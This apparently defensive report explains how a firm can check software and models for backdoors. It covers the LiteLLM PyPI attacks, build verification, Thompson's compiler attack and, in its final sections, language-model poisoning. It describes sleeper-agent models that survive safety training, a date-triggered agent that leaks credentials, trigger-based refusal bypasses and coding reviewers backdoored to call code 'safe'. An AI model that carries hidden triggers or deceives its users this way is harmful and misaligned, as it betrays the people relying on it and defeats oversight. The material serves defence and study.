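The researchers tested Lily on 13 open-source programs and ran each test 20 times. They used 432 safe commits (single recorded changes) and 13 with a backdoor, plus 50 safe releases and 50 with a backdoor.

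| | Runs that detected the backdoor | Runs with a false alarm on safe code |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 233 of 260 (90%) | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) |
| Releases | 828 of 1,000 (83%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Lily found each of the 13 backdoors in at least one of the 20 runs, so repeating a run improves the chance of finding a backdoor. Three of the backdoors reproduce real attacks, on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The researchers invented the other ten, and real attackers may make different choices.

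Lily cannot find a backdoor that was already in the program when the comparisons began, because both versions then behave the same way. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest a one-off audit first with ROSA, their earlier tool, which often needs several hours and usually produces several false alarms. Lily also needs a harness, a small program that feeds the generated inputs to the software. For three of the 13 test programs, the old releases had only rudimentary harnesses, and Lily caught the backdoor in fewer than half the runs. If the gateway's developers haven't written a harness, somebody else would have to. The test programs included image libraries, file servers and a database, but no AI software.

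### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 4.3 percent sounds low, but almost all releases are safe. Suppose that one release in 10,000 contains a backdoor. Nobody knows the true figure, and this one is only for illustration. Out of a million releases, Lily would then produce these alarms:

| | Releases | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a backdoor | 100 | 83 |
| Without a backdoor | 999,900 | 42,996 |
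| Total | 1,000,000 | 43,079 |

About one alarm in 520 would be real, since 43,079 divided by 83 is about 519. If backdoors were ten times as common, about one alarm in 53 would be real.

Suppose the insurance firm uses 200 packages and each has a new release every month. The firm would check 2,400 releases a year and get about 103 false alarms, or two a week. It would catch a real backdoor about once every five years, after dismissing more than 500 false alarms. By then whoever handles the alarms may have stopped looking carefully. Checking a single commit has a much lower false-alarm rate, but a release can contain hundreds of commits. Checking a hundred commits would produce an average of 0.2 false alarms, compared with 0.043 from checking the finished release once.

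The firm can manage this work only if each alarm is quick to check. Lily's reports on the backdoored releases averaged between one and 12 lines, even for the largest updates. If the firm needed 15 minutes per alarm, 103 alarms would take 26 hours a year. If it had to read 5,000 changed lines each time, at the 400 lines an hour assumed for human reviewers, the same alarms would take almost 1,300 hours. But those report lengths are for real backdoors, and reports on false alarms may be longer or harder to check.

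Some evidence suggests that people can work this fast. The three experts in Guo and colleagues' study judged 7,787 suspected packages in about 287 hours of combined work, or a little over two minutes per package. They were this quick because they read only the code around the lines that scanners had marked. Most of that malware was blatant, and a subtle backdoor would take longer.

The 4.3 percent false-alarm rate is uncertain because 40 of the 43 false alarms came from two releases of the sound library libsndfile, which set off an alarm in every run. For the other 12 programs the rate was 0.3 percent, and at that rate about one alarm in 40 would be real. A firm would therefore benefit from trying the tool on past releases of its own packages before deciding whether it can handle the alarms.

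Scanners for ordinary malware have an easier task, because malware is probably more common among new uploads than backdoors are among updates. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that examined 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with two false alarms a day, so more than half of its alarms were real. At a large software company that used 1,596 packages, the researchers made the detector much more sensitive and got 1.24 false alarms a day, which they considered a few minutes' work to check.

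A firm that can't examine everything could start with the most exposed projects. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to help score 66 important Debian packages on how vulnerable they are to an attack like the one on XZ Utils. A high score means that a project would be easier to attack, not that anyone has attacked it.

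### AI models as reviewers

AI reviewers have become good at finding backdoors in source code. In tests reported in *CyberDual* (2026), one AI agent planted attacks in real software among ordinary maintenance changes, and another agent reviewed the code and could edit it. Three reviewing agents caught 85, 88 and 91 percent of the attacks, so even the best, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, missed about one in eleven.

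Finding a backdoor in a compiled program is harder, because compiling removes most of the names and structure that make source code readable. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in four open-source network programs and gave AI agents the compiled files, without the source code, and free analysis tools such as Ghidra. They say a skilled specialist could find these backdoors relatively easily. The best model in their first results, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 percent of the backdoors. Across the models tested, 28 percent of the checks on clean programs ended in a false alarm.

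In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes by searching for the parts of the program that could run commands. In another, Opus 4.6 found the function that ran commands sent by a stranger over the network, but classified it as probably a normal feature without checking where the commands came from. Gemini 3 Pro described in detail a backdoor that did not exist.

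The later ranking in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covers 26 models and 33 tasks. One version of GPT-5.2 found 46 percent of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 percent with false alarms on 17 percent of clean programs. The GPT-5.2 version would be far more useful to the insurance firm, but there are too few tasks to show that its false alarm rate is below 0.001 percent, as Grabowski and colleagues say it should be. All the models in the ranking are older than those in *CyberDual*, so current ones may well do better.

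AI models can scan packages for ordinary malware cheaply. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 4,884 npm files, half of them malicious. GPT-5.6 Luna missed 7.3 percent of the malicious files and flagged almost none of the harmless ones. The whole test cost $8.73, less than a fifth of a cent per file.

It did much worse on the 512 largest files, missing 35 percent of the malicious ones. About 30 percent of these files were too long for the model to read, and the researchers counted an unread malicious file as a miss. Attackers exploit this limit by making files enormous. They can also include text meant to mislead the model. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues wrote a program that unscrambles and shortens files before the model sees them, which cut the misses among large files to 19 percent. The firm should check whether its scanner reports the files it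 skipped, because otherwise a skipped file looks the same as a clean one.

### Accidental flaws

Studies of accidental flaws give similar percentages, but they don't measure how well tools find backdoors, because nobody designed those flaws to escape notice. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), AI agents reviewed 265 changes that had each introduced a vulnerability. An agent using the model Grok 4.6 found 78 percent of the vulnerabilities, and each scan took an average of about 13 minutes and cost about $3.20. The volunteers in the human experiments did worse on most of the flaws they were given, but they read different code, so the results are not directly comparable.

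Claude Opus 5 caught 72 percent of ordinary programming errors at $2.97 per review, according to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). AI reviewers did worse on a company's large internal repositories, where fewer errors were visible in the changed lines and finding them took more knowledge of the system. Combining the findings of several reviewers raised the share caught to 82 percent, although this can also increase false alarms.

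Scanning the firm's 2,400 releases at $3.20 each would cost about $7,700 a year. The real cost would probably be higher, because a release contains many changes. It would still be much less than the almost $100,000 a year for human review of weekly gateway updates alone.

### Harmful code split between packages

In December 2026 the security company Island described a PyPI campaign that split harmful code between packages, a trick that AWS has also seen. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports that the campaign began in September and used eight packages, published in pairs. One package in the latest pair was a working tool for reading email, with harmful data disguised as a settings file. The other, from a different PyPI account, contained the code that loads the data. Scanned separately, the first looked like a program reading its settings,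 and the second looked like a general tool for loading settings.

Running the email tool on its own would not have exposed the harmful code either, because it stayed inactive unless the same program had already loaded requests, a popular package for fetching web pages. Many projects load requests, but a scanner testing a single package usually doesn't.

The firm therefore has to examine the packages together. Testing every pair among 200 packages would take 19,900 tests, so a more practical approach is to install the complete set on an isolated machine, run the gateway as the staff would use it, and watch what it does. Such a test could have spotted the malware in this campaign, which fetched further instructions from the internet and added a file that runs whenever Python starts. Uninstalling the package is not enough, because that file keeps working afterward.

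### The skill a customer still needs

AI has made it much easier to get a first opinion on whether code contains a backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues point out that models could not reliably operate Ghidra a year earlier, and that a developer with no reverse-engineering experience can now have an agent do a first analysis. The insurance firm's administrator could ask an agent to review an update to the gateway and explain each suspicious line in plain language.

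Judging that opinion still takes skill. The invented backdoor came with precise locations and a plausible explanation, and only someone able to read the program's source code could see that it didn't exist. Catching the missed backdoor required asking where the command came from, which an ordinary programmer could do but someone who can't program probably wouldn't think to do.

The firm can reduce this problem by asking for evidence it can test. Lily's reports include the input that set off the alarm, so a programmer can run it on both versions in an isolated environment and see the difference. An AI reviewer can also supply a triggering input, which the firm can run to check the reviewer's claim. If the reviewer finds nothing, the firm has no input to test and has to rely on how well the reviewer has done elsewhere.

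The customer also has to trust the reviewing tool. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) examines coding assistants with a backdoor in their instructions, which makes them answer "safe" when the code contains a certain trigger. If such an assistant judges all other code correctly, a trial on ordinary examples will not reveal the problem. A government can also put pressure on a tool's supplier, and attackers can tamper with the tool, as the attack on the build system of the scanner Trivy showed.

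A second AI reviewer from another supplier helps, provided it doesn't run the same model under a different name. A tool like Lily is a more independent second check, because its alarms depend on what the program did when it ran, not on a model's assessment of the code. The firm should also run an AI reviewer on a machine without passwords or customer data, since it opens files that may be harmful.

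## Checking that the installed package matches the source

On the morning of 24 March 2026, LiteLLM's public source code contained no malware, but attackers had put different files on PyPI. The insurance firm could have installed malware just by installing the gateway by name. In October, an attacker got LiteLLM's own release process to publish malware. Comparing the package with the public source would have exposed both attacks.

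### LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM used Trivy, a security scanner, in its automated build process. Attackers had tampered with Trivy and used it to obtain a token that let them upload files to PyPI as LiteLLM. At 10:39 UTC they uploaded version 1.82.7, which had malicious code in the gateway's main server file. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. It added a file that ran the malicious code whenever any Python program started. The code collected passwords and keys and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers bypassed the release process and that the source code on GitHub was clean.

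Accounts differ on how long the files were available, but PyPI's figure of about two and a half hours is better than the roughly 40 minutes given in the *Security Update* and LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). PyPI carried out the quarantine that stopped further downloads, and it measured 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes from the upload to the quarantine. These times fit Integrity360's account, which says that researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after a mistake in it had made it start endless copies of itself and crash their system. If the files had been available for only 40 minutes, PyPI would have blocked them at about 11:19, before that discovery.

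The security company SOCRadar says an August 2026 analysis dates the start of the exposure to before the PyPI uploads, but an earlier start wouldn't change how long these two files were available. A firm checking its own machines should look at every installation made between 10:39 and 16:00, the range LiteLLM gives.

People and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations used whichever version was latest. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it used pinned dependencies.

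### LiteLLM in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM moved its releases to a separate repository to make the release passwords harder for an attacker to reach. It also stopped using a permanent PyPI token. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain how an attacker got in anyway. Most of the exact times come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

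| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff remove the file but don't cancel the key. |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the tool and steals the GitHub token of the organization's owner, followed by the tokens of two engineers. |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker makes the release process take its source from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`. |
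| 11:39 | The release process starts publishing version 1.107.0 on PyPI. Container images follow at 11:46. |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack. |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release. |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images. |

LiteLLM normally required one engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a device in its office, to approve it. It had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have switched off the rule anyway, and think the attacker used separate accounts to attract less attention.

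The package was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying customers' stolen Amazon passwords and keys.

### Which checks would have exposed the attacks

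*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how the security company SafeDep compared the October release with the public source, file by file. PyPI had the release as a source code archive and as seven wheels for different operating systems. Wheels are the files that Python's installer normally uses.

The wheels contained three files, `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`, that were in neither the public source nor the source archive. The archive's only malicious change was one line in a settings file, `data = "cook"`, which told the build tool to add a folder of that name. To detect the tampering, someone who read only the archive would have had to notice that line and wonder where the folder was.

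A wheel is a ZIP archive that includes a list of its contents, so the firm's administrator could have opened it and compared the list with the repository in a few minutes, without building anything. Python automatically runs any file called `sitecustomize.py` when it starts, so anyone who saw one listed in a gateway's package would have good reason to ask why it was there.

| Check | March | October |
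|---|---|---|
| Reading the public source | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Comparing the file with PyPI's hash | Passes | Passes |
| Checking for the project's signature or build record | Little use, because LiteLLM adopted PyPI's signed build records only afterwards | Passes, because the project's own process made the release |
| Comparing the package with the public source | Shows added code and, in 1.82.8, an extra file | Shows three extra files |

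An automatic comparison would also have flagged earlier, harmless LiteLLM releases. SafeDep found four other edited files in the October release, each with an added line pointing to the project's description, and harmless releases had the same edits. Someone therefore had to look at the differences to see which files were affected.

After the March attack, LiteLLM compared each release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the corresponding version of the source and found that they all matched. A second company, Veria Labs, reviewed the result.

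### Rebuilding a package

Comparing file lists works best for packages that contain Python code almost exactly as programmers wrote it. If the package includes compiled programs, as the gateway now does, the firm can't compare them directly with the source code. Someone has to rebuild the package from source and compare the two builds.

1. **Find the exact source.** Projects usually attach a label, called a tag, to the version they release. The tag for LiteLLM 1.107.0 led to source code that called itself version 1.108.0. SafeDep found that the released archive was closer to a version recorded almost two hours later. When there is no suitable tag, the person rebuilding the package has to search the project's history around the release date.
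2. **Recreate the tools and settings.** These include the versions of Python, the build tool and every dependency that the build uses. Many tools also write the date into their output, so the person must set the date that the original build used.
3. **Build the package.** This should happen on a clean, isolated machine, preferably with the language's standard build command. Running the project's own release script could repeat the attack, since the script may be what the attacker changed.
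4. **Compare the results.** If the hashes match, the files are identical. If they don't, a free program called diffoscope can unpack both files and show what differs.

The person rebuilding the package must start from a source that the firm has chosen independently. If someone had rebuilt the October release from the look-alike repository, both copies would have contained the malware and could have matched.

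The firm must also test the particular file it will install, because one version can have several files. Until July 2026, somebody with a stolen token could add a file to a years-old release on PyPI. Willison quotes PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days.

A programmer familiar with Python packaging could probably rebuild a simple package in less than an hour. The gateway is harder because part of it is written in Rust and needs compiling. The first rebuild might take a day or more, but later releases should be quicker if the build process stays the same.

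### Reproducible and verifiable builds

An outsider can repeat a reproducible build only with the right source, tools and instructions. The build is also verifiable if the outsider can work these out from the published package. A reproducible build may not be verifiable if the developer never says which compiler version it needs.

Solarin and colleagues measured this difference in August 2026 with a program that tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from PyPI, npm, Crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby). The program used only public information from the package, its registry entry and the linked repository. When it built each package twice, the two copies were identical for 93 to 100 percent of packages, depending on the registry, but far fewer matched the package that the developers had published.

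The researchers accepted three levels of match:

| Level | What must match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-identical | The entire package | Nothing |
| Content-identical | Every file inside the package | Details of the archive, such as dates and the order of files |
| Code-identical | The program's code | Documentation and certain automatically generated information |

The third level avoids many false alarms, but an attacker can hide code among the permitted differences if the list is too broad. The researchers' list, for example, includes automatically generated files called `_version.py`. These files normally hold only a version number, but Python can run any code in them, so the firm should check what has changed there. The October malware would have failed at all three levels because its three files were not on the list.

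For packages without attestations, 53 to 87 percent of the rebuilds that finished reached one of these levels. When a rebuild didn't finish, it was often because the program couldn't find the right source. The next table also shows the results as a share of all attempts. Its last two columns are calculated from the study's figures.

| Registry | Rebuilds that finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | All attempts that matched | The same, for packages with attestations |
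|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 75% | 87% | 65% | 84% |
| npm | 51% | 53% | 27% | 53% |
| PyPI | 49% | 65% | 32% | 75% |
| RubyGems | 71% | 79% | 56% | 72% |

An outsider could automatically match only about one in three ordinary PyPI packages to their source. Even that figure is slightly too high, because the researchers excluded packages with no valid link to a public repository, which made up 15 to 42 percent of packages depending on the registry.

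Packages with an attestation matched their source much more often, but only 2.0 to 6.6 percent of packages had one. When the researchers ignored the attestations and searched for the source of the same packages in the usual way, the share that matched fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, so the attestation itself wasn't the main reason for the better results. Projects that publish attestations apparently tend to have tidier build processes.

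### Why harmless packages don't match

The researchers traced the differences in 134 packages with attestations, using AI coding agents for most of the work, and identified 185 causes. The most common type, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For example, one package's original build used Cython 3.2.3 and the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated slightly different code. Another 38 cases came from release processes that edited the source before building, and 28 from extra files that the release process generated. Together, these three types made up 61 percent of the total.

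Compiled code was especially hard to match because it depends on the compiler and the machine. Packages built with maturin, the tool LiteLLM uses for its Rust code, matched far less often than packages containing only Python. A package's size and popularity made little difference to whether it matched, so a famous package isn't necessarily easier to check.

Rerunning a project's own release process improved the result for only five of the 210 packages the researchers tried it with. Most release processes failed to run outside the service their developers had written them for.

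Suppose the firm tried to rebuild all 2,400 releases it uses each year, and its results matched those for PyPI packages without attestations. About 1,220 rebuilds wouldn't finish. About 420 would finish but not match, and almost all of these differences would be harmless. The researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes investigating each package by hand, so checking all 420 would take 210 to 420 hours. It should take less time in practice, because a package often differs for the same reason in each release. For instance, the firm could record LiteLLM's four added lines as harmless and investigate only if something else changes.

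This would still be too much for many firms. A more realistic plan is to rebuild the gateway and the few other packages that handle passwords, compare file lists for the rest, and use other people's rebuilds where they exist.

### Rebuilds by Google and Debian

Google's free OSS Rebuild service rebuilds popular packages from PyPI, npm and Crates.io. When a rebuild matches the published package, Google publishes a signed statement, so customers don't have to repeat the work. They have to trust Google's result, but an attacker would need to compromise both the original build process and Google's.

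Solarin and colleagues compared their program with Google's OSS Rebuild on 600 popular packages, half of which OSS Rebuild already covered. Their program matched 55 percent of the packages and OSS Rebuild matched 26 percent. Neither could match the remaining 39 percent. On the npm packages that OSS Rebuild covered, it matched 46 percent and their program matched 39 percent, because Google keeps special instructions for packages that transform their JavaScript before release. The researchers were testing their own program, but the npm result shows that careful instructions for each package can work better than a general method.

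Debian does much better because it builds packages on its own machines. It records the exact version of every tool and keeps old versions, so outsiders don't have to guess which ones were used. To test whether a package is reproducible, Debian builds it twice under different conditions, such as a different date and folder. For several years, more than nine in ten packages have been reproducible on ordinary PCs in these tests.

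Since late 2024 Debian has also run a service that rebuilds the packages it actually distributes, which is closer to what a customer needs. Debian 13, released in August 2025, includes a program called debian-repro-status that looks up the results for every Debian package installed on a machine. The firm's administrator can run it in a few minutes. It won't cover the gateway if the firm installed it from PyPI.

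Package registries could probably improve a lot. In 2025 Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues studied six package distribution systems and found that fairly simple changes to build tools could make nearly all packages reproducible, without extra work by individual developers. Registries would also have to record the tools and source used to build each package so that outsiders could verify it.

### Signatures, attestations and Trusted Publishing

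Most packages can't yet be matched to their source by rebuilding them, so customers often rely on a signed record of the original build. These records differ in what they cover.

| Record | What it shows if it is valid | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a package | Somebody with the signing key, or access to the signing process, signed this file | Who that was, and how they made the file |
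| Provenance attestation | A particular build service made this file, starting from a particular repository and version | Whether the source was good, and whether the build also used code from elsewhere |
| Trusted Publishing | The upload came from a build process that the project had registered with the registry | Whether somebody had altered that process |

Trusted Publishing replaces the permanent token that the attackers stole in March. A project tells PyPI which automated process may publish its packages. When that process runs, its hosting service confirms the process's identity to PyPI, which then issues a token that expires soon, so a thief can't use it months later.

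Trusted Publishing removes the weakness that the attackers used in March, provided the project also cancels its old tokens. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, which Mozilla.ai published after that attack, goes further and claims that Trusted Publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely". But in October the attacker used the approved process, and LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version.

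An attestation can be accurate and still describe a bad release. If it names the look-alike repository `Berri-AI/litellm`, the signature will be valid, and the only clue will be the extra hyphen. If the release process is in one repository and fetches the program from another, there may be no clue at all, because the attestation may name only the first. Solarin and colleagues also found unintentionally misleading attestations, which named the source version that had started the release even though the release process then changed the source before building.

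The firm should therefore record the correct repository and build process when it first approves the gateway, and have a program check that each new attestation is valid and matches this record. It should also check that the source version named in the attestation is in the project's public history. An administrator can set this up in a few hours, and it then takes almost no time. If a project that normally publishes attestations stops, the firm should wait to install new versions until it knows why.

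### The SLSA levels

SLSA gives suppliers and customers a common scale for build records. It has three build levels, and each includes the requirements of the level below.

| Build level | Requirement | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a record of how the package was built | Helps to find mistakes, but anybody could forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service makes and signs the record | Makes it harder to alter the package or the record after the build |
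| 3 | The service separates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Makes it harder for one build to affect another or forge its record |

A Level 3 build of the look-alike repository would still contain the malware, since SLSA's build levels don't cover the source. SLSA later added levels for source code, the highest of which requires a second person to approve each change. That approval would help against a single dishonest maintainer or stolen account, but probably not against the October attacker, who had the owner's token.

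A supplier that advertises "SLSA Level 3" should be able to say whether the level applies to the build or the source, and which packages it covers. The gateway may have a Level 3 build while many of its dependencies have no attestation.

### Ken Thompson's compiler

Even when a rebuild matches the installed package exactly, both can contain a backdoor if they were built with the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

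Compilers are programs too, and developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles. They use the existing compiler to turn the source of the next version into a working program. Thompson used this to hide a backdoor in three steps:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that the compiler would recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. Anyone who read the login program's source would find nothing, but somebody who read the compiler's source would see the change.
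2. He added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He then compiled this version.
3. He removed both changes from the source. When somebody used the compromised compiler on this clean source, it put the changes back into the new compiler.

From then on, the source of both programs was clean, but each new compiler still added the secret password to the login program. Recompiling everything from source did not help, because the compiler itself inserted the backdoor. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

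The programmer Russ Cox published Thompson's original code in 2023. It is about a hundred lines long, but it had to handle only one small compiler and one login program. A modern version would have to keep recognising programs as their developers changed them, which is considerably harder.

Nobody is publicly known to have used the full method against a major compiler, but attackers have used simpler versions. In 2015 Chinese app developers downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming software, from file-sharing sites because Apple's servers were slow. The altered copies added malicious code, known as XcodeGhost, to the developers' apps, including the popular messaging app WeChat. The developers' source code was clean, and anyone who built it with the same altered copy would have got the same result.

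### Diverse double-compiling

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's attack and described it in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral thesis. The test uses a second, unrelated compiler. Suppose somebody wants to check compiler A and has its source code. The second compiler, B, can also compile that source.

First, the tester uses A to compile its own source and checks that the result is identical to A. This confirms that the tester has the right source and settings, although a compiler with Thompson's backdoor would pass. The actual test follows:

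1. Use B to compile A's source. Call the result A1.
2. Use A1 to compile A's source again. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with the original A, bit by bit.

A1 will differ from A, and may be slower, because B has its own way of choosing machine instructions. But B compiled A1 from A's source, so A1 should compile code by the same rules as A. If A has not been tampered with, the two should therefore produce identical results from the same source, and A2 should be identical to A.

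If A contains Thompson's backdoor, A2 will differ from the original A. The backdoor is not in the source, so B doesn't put it in A1, and A1 doesn't put it in A2.

The test works only if B compiles A's source correctly, which it may not do if the source uses features that only A supports. A must also always produce the same output from the same source and settings. The tester needs the complete source and the original settings, and the computer and comparison program must not falsify the result.

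B can contain backdoors, as long as none would affect this test in the same way as the backdoor in A. An attacker who had compromised both compilers could pass the test, so the tester should choose a compiler from a different developer, preferably one with a separate history. The tester can also repeat the test with a third compiler.

Wheeler tried the method on several compilers. The first comparison failed for tcc, a small C compiler, and he traced the difference to ordinary bugs. The test detected a Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate version of Thompson's attack. Wheeler also used Intel's compiler to check a version of GCC, the compiler most commonly used to build Linux, and got a perfect match.

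A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source. Any backdoor in that source will also be in A2, so people still have to read the source, and GCC has millions of lines. The insurance firm would not normally run this test itself. The test takes a compiler specialist, and one published result can serve everyone who uses the same compiler, provided they compare hashes to confirm they have the copy the specialist tested.

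### Building from a tiny program

Another approach, called bootstrapping, is to start not with a large compiler but with a program small enough to check by hand. People use that program to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they have a modern compiler.

The GNU Guix project, which develops a system for building and installing software on Linux, announced such a process in April 2023. It starts with a 357-byte program that reads pairs of letters and digits from a text file and turns each pair into one byte. A specialist with a processor manual could check every instruction in the program, probably within a day.

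The 357-byte program builds a better version of itself, which can handle labels and longer programs. Further steps produce an assembler, which lets programmers write instructions as short words, and then a very simple C compiler. This compiler makes it possible to build larger ones, including tcc, an old version of GCC and finally a modern version. People can read the source of the next program at every step, so they don't have to accept a finished compiler without knowing where it came from.

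The process still has gaps. When Guix announced it, the build ran on an existing Linux kernel and used a ready-made copy of the program Guile to control the steps. Other projects are trying to remove such dependencies. Somebody also has to read the source of all the intermediate compilers. None of this would reveal a backdoor in the processor.

Firms can use a system whose developers have already done this work, but few AI programs come from such a system. The usual PyTorch package for NVIDIA graphics chips also relies on libraries that NVIDIA distributes only in compiled form. The insurance firm can check the hashes and signatures of these libraries, but it can't rebuild the libraries from source.

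## Checking an open-weight model for hidden behaviour

The insurance firm keeps its medical claims private by running an open-weight model on its own servers, but it still depends on whoever made the files. Opening a model file can start a hidden program, and somebody may have trained hidden behaviour into the weights. The firm can prevent most attacks through the file by choosing the file format carefully, but nobody has a method that can rule out hidden behaviour in the weights.

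### Files that run code when they open

Many older models come as pickle files, Python's usual format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can include calls to Python functions. An attacker can add a call that runs a system command and leave the genuine weights in place, so the model still loads and answers normally. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such an attack as ordinary malware and recommends malware scanners as the first defence.

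Scanners miss some malicious code in model files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were deliberately broken. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them, but Python ran the malicious code before it reached the broken part.

Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, has no place for instructions, so a program that loads the file has no code in it to run. The file starts with a table that gives the name, size and position of each block of numbers, and the rest is the numbers themselves. The program that reads the file could still have a bug, but an outside audit in 2023 found none that would let an attacker run code.

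Other files in the same download can still contain malicious code. Some models come with Python code for an unusual network design, and Hugging Face's software runs it if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. An administrator who turns that option on is installing another program, which needs the same checks as the gateway. Most chat models also include a template that formats the conversation as input for the model. In 2024 researchers found that a popular Python library for running models would execute code hidden in such a template.

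The firm's administrator can deal with most of this in under an hour by accepting only safetensors files, leaving `trust_remote_code` off, updating the loading software and opening the model on an isolated machine first.

### What a signature on a model proves

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Covering the whole folder is useful because a changed template can alter the model's answers even if the weights stay the same.

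As with a package, the signature shows only where the files came from, not how the developer trained the model. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned text would still sign the weights. If a small company has fine-tuned somebody else's model, or trained it a little further for a particular purpose, the company's signature also gives no assurance about the original developer's work.

### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

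A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

Suppose an attacker adds training documents in which a rare string always comes before a certain kind of text. Each document pushes the weights towards producing that text after the string. No other document contains the string, so nothing pushes the other way, and the model behaves almost exactly as before on everything else.

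The trigger can be quite ordinary. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that does its normal work but also sends passwords or keys to an attacker when the system date is in 2026. Anyone who tested it with a 2025 date would have seen nothing wrong.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built "sleeper agent" models that misbehaved only when the input contained a trigger. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one of them, training on inputs designed to provoke it, made it harder to detect.

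### 250 poisoned documents

An outsider who wants to poison a model has to get text into its training data, much of which comes from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed stays fairly constant as models get larger. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team behind the 2025 study came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

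Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 for every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

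Gibberish is harmless and easy to notice. The researchers chose it because they could measure it straight after the main training, before anyone had turned the model into an assistant. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model more complicated behaviour, such as approving false claims or writing subtly insecure code, which may need more examples. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the usual later training. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text.

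Their fine-tuning experiments came closer to a dangerous behaviour. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers often collect from contractors rather than the open web.

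The small number of documents needed to plant a backdoor matters mostly when outsiders attack an honest developer. A developer who wants a backdoor, or whose government demands one, controls all the training data and can use as many documents as necessary.

### Why ordinary testing misses triggers

The simplest way to look for a trigger is to try every possibility. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000<sup>3</sup>, or 10<sup>15</sup>, possible three-token triggers. The table is based on 1,000 tests a second, which would already take a lot of hardware.

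| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 3 tokens | 10<sup>15</sup> | about 32,000 years |

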